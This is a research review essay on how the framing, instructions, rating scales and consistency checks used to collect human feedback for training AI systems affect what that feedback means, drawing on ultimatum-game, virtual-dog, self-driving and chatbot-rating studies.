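In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants training an AI responder rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have paid more. Some participants would later make offers to the AI themselves, so accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Their rejections suggest that they weren't calculating how to earn more.

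The researchers conclude that trainers rely more on intuition than on deliberation. This is good evidence against a financial motive, but it doesn't rule out a considered motive. A participant could think it over and decide that an AI shouldn't accept unfair treatment, even if she would profit if it did.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) asked in *Opting In?* whether people have to take in information about training for it to affect them. In one experiment, some participants could choose whether to let their data train an AI and whether to read how it would do so. Most agreed to the training without reading the details, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about it. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and changes in behaviour.

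People chose whether to read, so readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Still, the contrast with the 2023 experiments, where a reminder appeared in every round, suggests that a sentence in a consent form may not lead anyone to act as a trainer. If half the participants in a simulated feedback experiment skip the instructions, the average would mix trainers' judgments with those of people who just said what they liked. Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they thought their feedback was for. But they should still compare everyone assigned to each set of instructions, because comparing only the careful readers would lose the benefit of random assignment.

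### Distorted preferences or a different question?

Treiman and colleagues see their results as a problem for algorithms designed to learn unbiased human preferences. On this reading, the control group's behavior reflects what people really want, and the training instruction distorts it.

But the two groups may have been answering different questions. People in the control group decided whether they wanted $2 or nothing, while trainers also decided whether an AI should make offers like this to other people. Someone can reasonably take the $2 and still oppose a system that offers everybody $2 out of $10. If the trainers reasoned this way, their choices reveal a preference that people can't express in the ordinary game.

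The ordinary game is not a neutral baseline either. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of what affects people's choices in the game, links rejection of unfair offers to having earned the money and to having a better option elsewhere. People tend to accept unfair offers when they cannot punish the proposer. A control group therefore also shows what people do under one set of circumstances that the researcher chose.

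In the experiment with an AI that only others would meet, trainers gave up money for strangers. This supports the sincere reading, but it also fits the other explanations. Participants were reminded about training in every round, so they could easily guess that the researchers were interested in whether they taught the AI something good. Treating strangers fairly also makes a person look good, and a picture of a webcam may have made trainers feel watched. The control group didn't see the picture, so the experiments can't separate its effect from that of the training.

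The researchers also didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that trainers may not have felt a strong obligation to make AI more ethical, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The 2023 paper raises another possibility, that people train an AI fairly for others because they expect others to do the same for them.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) found less generosity in the dictator game, in which one person divides the money and the other has no say. Participants knew that their choices would train an algorithm whose decisions would affect a later group's payoffs. They behaved more prosocially only when the algorithm's future choices might also harm them. Generosity in the dictator game directly costs the person who decides, whereas rejecting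 an insulting offer in the ultimatum game costs little and may be satisfying in itself. People may therefore care less about training AI well for strangers than the ultimatum game suggests.

These experiments show convincingly that telling people about training can change what they do, but they don't show that the change is a distortion. The answers people give as trainers may be more useful to a researcher who wants to know how a system should treat everyone, though they are probably less useful for predicting which responses people will enjoy when they use a chatbot alone.

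### Beliefs about what the AI can do

A trainer's judgment may also depend on how competent she thinks the AI is. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Someone who trusts the car might prefer the short road, but someone who expects it to make mistakes should prefer the long one, even if she has just watched a video of the car driving perfectly along the cliff.

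Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, formalise this idea. In their simplest example, a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a point where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10, depending on what it does next. If a rater thinks it will choose correctly with probability p, the risky action is worth:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

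The rater should prefer the risky action only if p is above 0.5. Two raters with the same values can therefore give opposite feedback if one thinks p is 0.4 and the other thinks it is 0.6.

To test this with people, the researchers asked participants to help improve a simulated self-driving car by choosing one video from each of 15 pairs. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route, once faster and once more cautiously. Before starting, one group saw a video of the car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The two groups that saw a video then described which skills the car still needed to learn.

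People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues consider the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video.

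This evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-value. Of 259 participants, only 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight more to make the groups equal in size. They then analysed only the choices that participants felt extremely confident about. The videos may have affected participants' confidence, so this filter could have left different kinds of choices in the two groups. The crash video may also have created a demand effect, since people who watch a car crash and then list the skills the car lacks can easily guess that the researchers care about safety.

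If the same thing happens with chatbots, a participant's feedback will partly reflect what she has heard about AI. Someone who has read about chatbots inventing legal cases might reward an answer that tells her to consult a lawyer, while someone who thinks the system is reliable might find the same advice evasive. Researchers could measure this by asking participants what they expect the system to get wrong, preferably after the feedback task so the question doesn't influence their feedback.

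### The wording of the question and the training of raters

The question researchers ask can affect feedback even when everyone has the same goals and information. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants a driving game with fixed rules. The vehicle lost a point for every move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths.

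People can sensibly judge a path in at least two ways. They can add up the points the vehicle collects along it, called partial return, or measure how far the driver's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, called regret. A vehicle that collects two coins while driving away from its destination may do well on partial return and badly on regret. An RLHF algorithm has to assume that people use a particular method, and it can learn the wrong thing from their feedback if they use another.

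The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one method:

- **Showing the numbers.** Some participants saw each path's partial return or regret while choosing. Nobody told them to use it, but their choices came to match it closely.
- **Training.** Others learned to calculate one of the two quantities and to base their choices on it. This also worked well in the game they had practised.
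- **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered a question that pointed towards one method. This had a less consistent effect, which was statistically significant only for some methods and settings.

In a follow-up experiment, people who had learned in training to apply a method in one game didn't apply it in a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have been too tiring.

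The researchers had fixed the value of everything in the game, so the interventions changed how these participants turned those values into choices without needing to change what they thought was valuable. Such interventions are useful to a developer who has decided what raters should look for, but they can defeat the purpose of a public opinion study. If researchers train participants to reward balanced answers and then report that the public rewards balance, they have measured how well the training worked.

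A question that suggests a standard, such as "Which answer is more responsible?", creates a milder version of the problem. Researchers can randomise the wording and report how much the results change. If people prefer the same answer under several reasonable wordings, the preference is unlikely to come from any one wording.

### How researchers measure demand effects

Researchers can tell participants what results they expect, even though they can't directly observe what participants think a study is for. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this with 11 standard tasks from experimental economics, including the ultimatum game. They told some participants that they expected people given these instructions to choose higher values than they normally would, and told others that they expected lower values. The difference between the two groups'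 responses shows how much such hints can affect them.

Telling participants that the researchers expected higher or lower values produced an average gap of about 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers asked participants to choose higher or lower values as a favour, the gap was about 0.6. People therefore do adjust their behaviour to please a researcher, but much less when told what the researcher expects than when asked for a favour.

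The two hinted groups also give bounds on what people would do without any demand effect. This requires two assumptions. Each hint must push people in the intended direction, and the deliberate hint must be at least as strong as anything participants would have inferred on their own. The true average then lies between the averages of the two hinted groups. The same logic gives bounds on the difference between a treatment group and a control group:

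lowest difference = treatment group with the "lower" hint − control group with the "higher" hint

highest difference = treatment group with the "higher" hint − control group with the "lower" hint

If even the lowest difference is above zero, demand effects of this strength can't explain the result.

Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants. They told a random subset what the researchers expected to find, and the treatment effects stayed about the same. Even paying participants to respond in line with the hypothesis didn't consistently produce the predicted change. Many participants seem to have been unable to work out which responses would support the hypothesis, or unwilling to try.

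De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth measured how much a hint changes the level of people's responses, whereas Mummolo and Peterson measured the difference between experimental groups. A hint that raises every score by the same amount changes the level but not the difference.

### Do small effects carry over to "train this AI"?

Some results of simulated feedback experiments should be about as robust as those of ordinary survey experiments. If each participant sees only one version of an answer, with or without a disclaimer, she is unlikely to guess that the study is about disclaimers, and a demand effect would change the estimate only if it influenced the two groups differently. The purpose is much easier to guess if she sees both versions side by side.

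Results about absolute levels are less secure. Suppose participants in a study penalise 70% of answers that take a political side. Some may do so because they think a good trainer keeps an AI neutral, or because they think the researchers believe this, and they could raise the figure without guessing the study's hypothesis. It may be higher still if the instructions mention "safe" or "responsible" AI, because participants can infer from those words what kind of trainer the researchers have in mind.

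An instruction to train an AI is also closer to a request than to a hint about what the researchers expect. Participants learn that they are helping to build something and may want to do it well. To judge how far the instruction could shift the level of people's responses, the average of 0.6 standard deviations for explicit favours may therefore be a better guide than the average of 0.13 for hints. The differences in the ultimatum experiments were of a similar size, but they aren't directly comparable. Treiman and colleagues averaged each person's choices over many rounds, which removes noise and makes the same change in behaviour look larger in standard deviations. We also don't know how much of their effect came from demand.

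Nobody seems to have run the deliberate-hint test on people acting as trainers who reward and penalise chatbot answers. Until someone does, it is reasonable to trust differences between randomly assigned versions more than claims about how much the public rewards or penalises something overall.

### Separating role, purpose and expectation

A study could test this by randomising three things that the instruction to train an AI usually combines.

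Participants would score answers either as users, as if they had asked the question for themselves, or as trainers, according to how an AI should answer everyone. The researchers would tell them that the scores will be used only to describe public opinion or also to train an AI. To avoid lying to those told about training, the researchers could train a small model on their scores and never deploy it. The researchers would also tell participants that they expect a certain kind of answer to score higher than usual, that they expect it to score lower, or nothing about what they expect. The combinations make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 groups, all of which would score the same answers.

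Suppose the answers in question admit that the AI is unsure, and participants score them from −10 to 10. For the groups with the same stated purpose, the averages might look like this:

| Role | Told to expect lower scores | No hint | Told to expect higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Trainer | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Without a hint, trainers score these answers 1.5 points higher than users do. With hints, the difference could be as small as 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7 points or as large as 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. Demand effects of this strength could explain part of the gap but not all of it. The hints shift trainers' scores by 1.0 point and users' scores by only 0.3, so in this invented example the small demand effects from ordinary surveys would not carry over to trainers.

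Comparing the two stated purposes within each role would show whether participants score differently when an AI really learns from their scores. If trainers gave the same scores either way, researchers could ask people to imagine being trainers without training an AI. Participants' sense of their own influence could also affect their scores. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval varied the sources of an algorithm's training data, and with them the impact of each person's choices. A feedback study could tell some participants that their scores will count alongside those of thousands of others, which is closer to how RLHF works.

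The gap between trainers and users could still reflect social desirability, which the hints don't measure. Researchers could add a list experiment, or have participants score some answers privately and then score other answers knowing they will have to explain their scores to someone. If trainers became much stricter when they had to explain their scores but users did not, the trainer role would seem to make people worry more about how they look to others.

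Such a study would have to be large. Researchers need about 930 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. To detect that a hint's effect is 0.13 standard deviations larger for trainers than for users, they need about 1,860 in each of four groups. Having each person score several answers would reduce these numbers by making individual averages less noisy. Giving each person both roles would normally reduce them further, but the persistence Treiman and colleagues found makes this risky, because people who have just been trainers may keep judging like trainers.

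## Do people use reward and penalty scales in the same way?

People differ in how they turn a judgment into a number, so the answer with the highest average score may be one that most people like less than another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each score two answers to the same medical question, one hedged and one confident, from 0 to 100.

| | Hedged answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55 | 50 |
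| Ben | 58 | 52 |
| Carla | 10 | 90 |
| Average | 41 | 64 |

The confident answer's average score is 23 points higher, although Ana and Ben both prefer the hedged one. Carla decides the result because her scores for the two answers are 80 points apart, while Ana's and Ben's are 5 and 6 points apart.

A common correction is to standardise each person's scores using their own average and standard deviation, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu did with PRISM participants' stated priorities. When each person scores only two answers, their preferred answer then gets +1 and the other gets −1. The hedged answer now averages +0.33 and the confident one −0.33, which reverses the result.

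Whether standardising is an improvement depends on why Carla's scores are so far apart. She may use the whole slider for everything, so her 80 points could mean no more than Ana's 5, and the raw average would give her far too much influence. But she may care much more than Ana and Ben, perhaps because a hedged answer once left her without advice she urgently needed. Standardising would then discard important information about how strongly she feels.

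The scores can't settle which explanation is right. In a simple model, the gap between a person's two scores is:

gap in scores = how far she stretches the scale × how strongly she prefers one answer

Carla's 80 could be 16 × 5 or 1 × 80, and both fit perfectly. If Ana and Ben have a stretch of 1, their preferences for the hedged answer add up to 11. The hedged answer should win if Carla stretches the scale more than 80/11 ≈ 7.3 times as far as they do, and lose otherwise.

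Collecting more scores from Carla helps only in part. If she scores answers on every other topic between 45 and 55, we learn that she cares more about this topic than the others, but we still don't know whether she cares more than Ana does. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison, and solving it takes evidence from outside the scale, such as what each person would give up to get the answer she prefers. Even with that evidence, researchers would have to decide whether strong preferences should count for more, which they don't in most elections.

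### The same action can earn a reward or a penalty

A reward may also depend on what the AI did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing a green area. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for punishments (such as scolding), rewards (such as treats) and "Do Nothing" at zero.

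The researchers programmed the dog's moves in advance. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green area, others saw an "alright" dog that avoided it by a detour, and others saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the first step was the same in all three groups. The table shows the average feedback for that step.

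| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and penalised it when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles an action's "advantage", its value minus the value of what the learner usually does. If walking through the green area is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10, the detour has an advantage of +5 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −5 for a good dog.

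This explains the difference between the bad dog and the good one, but not why people penalised the alright dog, which had carried on as before. Perhaps they were annoyed that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, so the exact averages deserve some caution. However, feedback after bad behaviour differed clearly from feedback in the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both).

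Something similar could happen with chatbots. A participant who has just read three rambling answers may reward a fourth that is merely clear, but penalise the same answer after three excellent ones. Shuffling the order deals with this within a study, but an answer will still look better in a study where most of the others are poor. The effect may be weaker than with the dog, because participants who judge unconnected answers aren't watching a single learner.

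Expectations also affect what people mean by zero. Suppose one participant scores four answers +6, +3, +1 and −2. Another expects more from an AI and scores each answer five points lower, at +1, −2, −4 and −7. They agree on the order of the answers and the gaps between them, but the first penalises one answer and the second penalises three. So if a study finds that the public penalises half of an AI's answers, that result partly reflects what people expected of the AI.

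### Rewards as guidance and communication

People sometimes use rewards to influence what a learner does next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative messages, which they could attach to particular objects. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of the robot, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. The robot's learning algorithm could not interpret such hints. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that people could guide it, and it learned significantly better.

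On average, 69.8% of participants' messages were positive, and most people already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Some told interviewers they thought it would learn better that way. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have felt bad about sending negative messages, or stopped sending them because the robot seemed to ignore them. People use the reward less for encouragement when they have a separate button for it. Without that button, a researcher could mistake encouragement for approval of what the learner did.

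Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. In one experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 virtual dogs, which had to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. If a dog only wants as many treats as possible, rewarding steps along the way can lead it to walk back and forth collecting treats and never enter the house. The feedback of 36 participants contained a loophole of this kind. In later experiments, the dogs learned from the feedback, and people kept rewarding the intermediate steps even when the dogs exploited this. They seem to have meant a reward as "that was right" and expected the dog to understand.

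But they didn't all mean the same thing by "right". One group of 15 rewarded correct steps and penalised incorrect ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, including steps away from the house, although 11 of them had mentioned reaching the house when describing the task. (The split depends on the method. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, put 17 people in each group.) The first group would penalise a step along the path away from the house and the second would reward it, so its average score could be close to zero without anyone being indifferent. A polite chatbot answer that doesn't address the question might divide people in the same way.

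The size of a reward is also hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues told participants that the scale was balanced, with a mild shock at one end as negative as a few treats at the other were positive. They then asked whether a dog would prefer one shock followed by one biscuit to nothing. Sixteen people said yes, 16 said no and only 7 thought it would make no difference. The shock and the biscuit cancelled out for the group as a whole, but not for most individuals. An analyst who adds up each person's rewards and penalties therefore assumes a balance between them that few of these participants perceived.

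Rewards also shrank as the dogs improved. In an experiment with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for a simulated week. Participants kept rewarding it, but their rewards for the same correct steps fell by about 0.05 a day on a scale from −1 to 1. This was probably because a dog that has mastered a task needs less encouragement, not because participants had come to like the steps less.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, as long as the punishments communicate something. If participants think of penalties for an AI in this way, some may use −2 and −8 to communicate much the same thing.

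These experiments mostly involved simple tasks with a known goal. On contested questions, people may teach less and react more. Ho and colleagues note that when a learner makes only one choice, people would be expected to give the same feedback whether they mean it as a reward or as communication, so the loophole matters less for single answers than for long conversations. Even so, a penalty can mean that a participant dislikes an answer, thinks the AI can do better, or wants to steer it. Researchers who want to measure dislike should ask about it separately, for example by asking participants both how satisfied they would be with the answer and whether the AI should give more answers like it.

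### Do ratings and rankings agree?

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether people's scores put answers in the same order as their direct choices. Thirteen online workers scored 1,000 answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the same answers in 500 pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments per item and counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner by rating.

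| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and rankings gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One gave a winner and the other a tie | 45.0% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper reports that ratings and rankings disagree about 60% of the time. The ratings and rankings came from different people, so this figure doesn't measure how often people contradicted themselves. Most of the disagreements involve a tie. Two answers can both deserve a 6 out of 7 when people score them separately, even if one is slightly better. Among pairs with a winner on both measures, the winner was the same 66% of the time.

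That is still not much better than the 50% expected by chance, but people also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one worker's choices and the majority view of three others, counting a match as 1 and a tie on only one side as half. The same method gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% for ratings against rankings. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from asking different people about answers of similar quality. The format probably still matters somewhat, because the ratings and rankings each combined three people's judgments, which should have raised agreement above the level for a single worker.

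Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings in a third way, by showing people both answers side by side and asking them to score each from 1 to 7. These scores led to different verdicts from the scores given separately in 58% of 500 comparisons. This is a cleaner test because both sets of scores used the same scale. The researchers think people pay attention to different qualities when they can see both answers.

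However, they don't report how many of these differences involved ties. In the separate ratings, 40.8% of pairs were tied. If workers who saw the two answers together always gave them different scores, every one of those ties would count as an inconsistency, and only the remaining 17% or so of comparisons would be real reversals. Ties in the side-by-side scores would change this split, so the 58% alone can't show how often the preferred answer changed. Future studies should report ties and reversals separately, and have the same people use the same format twice to measure how much they disagree with themselves.

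It is plausible that people attend to different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them, but there is little evidence for it. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when comparing pairs. In the paper's example, however, the workers who compared the answers chose the dense one, and those who rated them marked it down for being dense.

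Whether people rate answers or compare them can also affect which AI looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to select the best of 64 answers to a prompt. When people compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the ranking-based selection won 45.1% of the time and the rating-based selection 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the two selections did about equally well.

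Instructions about ties also affect ratings. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgments, instructed raters to slightly prefer the shorter answer if they considered two answers tied. An analyst who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the raters liked brevity. Raters were also supposed to choose "slightly better" when a difference was a matter of personal preference, so a rater who felt strongly about an answer's tone might have had to choose the weakest grade.

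*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that the number of points on a scale can shift scores up or down while barely changing how the texts rank. A seven-level format lowered one automated judge's humour scores by 7.6 percentage points, and a three-level format raised its relevance scores by 5.9 points, but the rank correlations were 0.963 or higher. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that people's rankings are less stable. Still, when two studies use different scales, researchers should compare the order of the answers before they compare average scores.

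### Correcting for differences in scale use

Every available correction needs an assumption about what people's scores mean.

| Method | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Everyone's choice should count equally | How strongly people feel, and whether either answer is acceptable |
| Best-worst choice | People pick the best and the worst by the same standard | Strength, and the order of the answers in between |
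| Centring within person | People saw equally good answers and differ only in generosity | Whether someone disliked everything she saw |
| Standardising within person | Everyone's feelings vary equally widely | Real differences in how much people care |
| Anchoring vignettes | Everyone sees the fixed examples in the same way | Time, and differences in how much people care in general |
| Rater-specific thresholds | People's underlying judgments vary equally widely | Strong feelings that the model mistakes for scale use |

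In a pairwise comparison, the hedged answer beats the confident one by two votes to one, and Carla can't express how much she minds. Some researchers also ask people how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". This brings back the problem of people using scales differently, since what Carla calls "much better" may be what Ana calls "slightly better". A Bradley-Terry model doesn't recover strength of feeling either, because it uses only how often people choose each answer.

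Best-worst choice gets more information from each screen, but the usual summary can hide disagreement. Researchers often score an answer by subtracting its "worst" picks from its "best" picks. An answer that 40 people pick as best and 40 pick as worst scores zero, as does an answer that nobody picks. Reporting both counts solves this. It's harder to handle participants who pick the most useful answer as best and the most offensive as worst, because the same answer could be both.

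Centring subtracts each person's average from her scores. It would remove the difference between the two participants who disagreed only about zero. But like the PRISM regression, it leaves the spread of each person's scores unchanged, so the confident answer stays 23 points ahead in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla. Centring is mainly useful when people have scored different answers, but it can also mislead in that case, because someone who saw poor answers should have a low average, and centring removes it as if she were a harsh judge.

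Standardising also gives everyone's scores the same spread, so a person who barely cares and scores the two answers 50 and 51 has as much influence as Carla. With only a few scores per person, the standard deviation is a poor estimate of how widely someone uses the scale, so the correction can add a lot of noise.

Anchoring vignettes are fixed examples that every participant scores along with the answers being studied. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla also score a poor and an excellent answer to an unrelated factual question. The researcher then rescales each person's scores so that the poor answer is at 0 and the excellent one at 100.

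| | Poor example | Excellent example | Hedged, rescaled | Confident, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 47 | 57 | 80 | 30 |
| Ben | 49 | 59 | 90 | 30 |
| Carla | 5 | 95 | 6 | 94 |
| Average | | | 59 | 51 |

Carla also used almost the whole slider for the examples, so her strong scores don't show a special concern about hedging, and the hedged answer wins. If she had scored the examples 47 and 57, as Ana did, her 80-point gap would have become 800 points and the confident answer would have won easily. Vignettes can therefore distinguish someone who always uses extreme scores from someone who cares especially about this issue.

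This method can't show whether Carla cares more than Ana about answer quality in general, because it assumes that the difference between the two examples matters equally to both. The examples should therefore be ones that people are likely to agree on, such as a correct answer and one with an obvious error. The method also assumes that people score the examples the same way as the answers being studied, which may not hold if the examples concern facts and the answers concern abortion. And if participants start with a very poor example, later answers may look better by comparison, as the detour did after the bad dog. Mixing the examples in with the other answers should reduce this risk.

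One statistical way to attempt the correction is to use a model with rater-specific thresholds. The model assumes that each person forms an underlying judgment of an answer and has their own cut-offs for turning it into a score. Take a scale with a strong penalty, a mild penalty, no feedback, a mild reward and a strong reward. Ana's cut-offs might be −2, −1, 1 and 2, and Carla's −0.5, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. If both judge an answer to be worth 0.8, Ana gives no feedback and Carla gives a strong reward. The model estimates each person's cut-offs from all the answers they scored.

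Such a model doesn't require the points on the scale to be equally far apart, so it suits sliders that people use unevenly. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 79% of responses fell at or very near the five labelled points. But with five options, the model has to estimate four cut-offs per person, which requires many scores from each person. The usual version also assumes that everyone's underlying judgments vary equally widely. If Carla's feelings are stronger, the model will instead place her cut-offs close together.

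Researchers can check how much differences in scale use affect a result by reporting raw averages, standardised averages and direct choices together. If the same answer comes out ahead on all three, those differences are unlikely to explain the result. If it comes out ahead only on the raw average, as the confident answer does here, a few people with extreme scores may have decided the outcome.

When participants are randomly assigned to see different versions of an answer, differences in how generously they score add noise but don't favour either version. These differences can bias comparisons between countries or age groups, because one group may score more generously than another. If French participants score an answer 8 points lower than Brazilians do, and also score the fixed examples 8 points lower, the gap probably reflects how they use the scale.

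## Do the responses reflect stable preferences?

People mostly repeat a judgment when one option is clearly better, but change it fairly often when the choice is close. When researchers asked people to make the same moral choices several times over two weeks, up to 20% of responses to a given case differed from the person's usual choice. There is less evidence on AI answers, because few studies ask people to judge the same answer twice.

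### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several political issues barely predicted what they said when pollsters asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this research, explain that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

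Suppose a participant compares two AI answers about whether central banks should issue digital currencies. She has never thought about the subject and both answers read well, so she picks the first. The researcher records a preference, but the participant might as easily have picked the other answer.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already hold. Suppose a participant scores an answer on assisted dying that sets out both sides. He may find it fair and give it 85 points if he has just read a preachy answer, but find it evasive and give it 55 if he has just read a frank one. He cares about both fairness and frankness but has never decided how much each should count, so the previous answer affects how he weighs them. Wording can also change people's preferences. They choose differently when told that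 a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

Researchers can learn something about what he values from his scores if they keep in mind the conditions under which he gave them, but they can learn nothing about what she values from hers. With only one response per person, they can't tell the two cases apart.

### Consistency tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues add two categories. A measurement artefact is a response from someone who misread the answer or the task, and a genuine preference is a real view, which may still be unsettled. To illustrate all four categories, they looked for PRISM participants whose scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points, and found 44 cases.

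| Category | The AI's answer | Scores from one person | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 2% |

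The percentages depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. The researchers classified every inconsistency about greetings and thanks as a non-attitude, and none of those about contested values, though only four of the 44 cases involved such values. So the clearest non-attitudes they found concern small talk, where the result matters little.

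Some cases may also have a simpler explanation. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is where the PRISM slider started, so the participant may have barely touched it. In later turns, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, so some of the identical answers may have been on the screen together.

In principle, a researcher can run four kinds of test:

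- **Time.** Does the person judge the same item the same way later?
- **Wording.** Does she judge two versions of an item the same way if only the wording differs?
- **Order.** Does her choice survive when the answers swap places?
- **Related items.** Does she take a coherent position across items that involve the same value?

Ghafouri and colleagues' headline rates of inconsistency are hard to interpret. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts whose answers the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, but only 65 of those involved identical answers. In the others, the participant may have thought that one answer was better.

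The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of her pairs, but this figure probably has the same problem on a larger scale. One of the paper's robustness checks used 43,933 pairs, which is close to the roughly 48,000 we would get by pairing the four answers that participants scored for each opening prompt (8,011 conversations with six pairs each). Participants were supposed to score those answers differently.

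In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. By the 15-point rule, 35.7% of 673 observations were inconsistent. However, in four of the seven pairs of prompts, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Their more detailed figures imply that in roughly 100 of the 240 "inconsistencies", people correctly rated the more harmful prompt higher.

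The other three pairs are a better test because one researcher judged that the requests in each pair were the same but worded differently. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. This is good evidence that wording matters a lot to a minority of raters, although it depends on three pairs and one researcher's judgment.

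### Does filtering remove noise or a kind of person?

A developer might want to exclude raters who are less consistent than others. According to the paper's abstract, removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points.

The second figure means that the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

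For the first figure, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts behind the 18.6%. If that percentage combines both counts, which would fit a total of about 150 prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing half the raters at random would also change some verdicts, and without that comparison the paper can't show how much of the change comes from inconsistency.

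There is a more basic problem with the filter, which is that it doesn't use repeated items. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict a person's ratings. But a theme can contain both harmless and dangerous requests. Suppose one person rates five privacy prompts 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90, and another rates them 10, 90, 20, 85 and 15 because she thinks three of them are harmless. The second person's ratings vary far more within the theme, so she is likely to get the higher ratio, even if she would give the same ratings next month.

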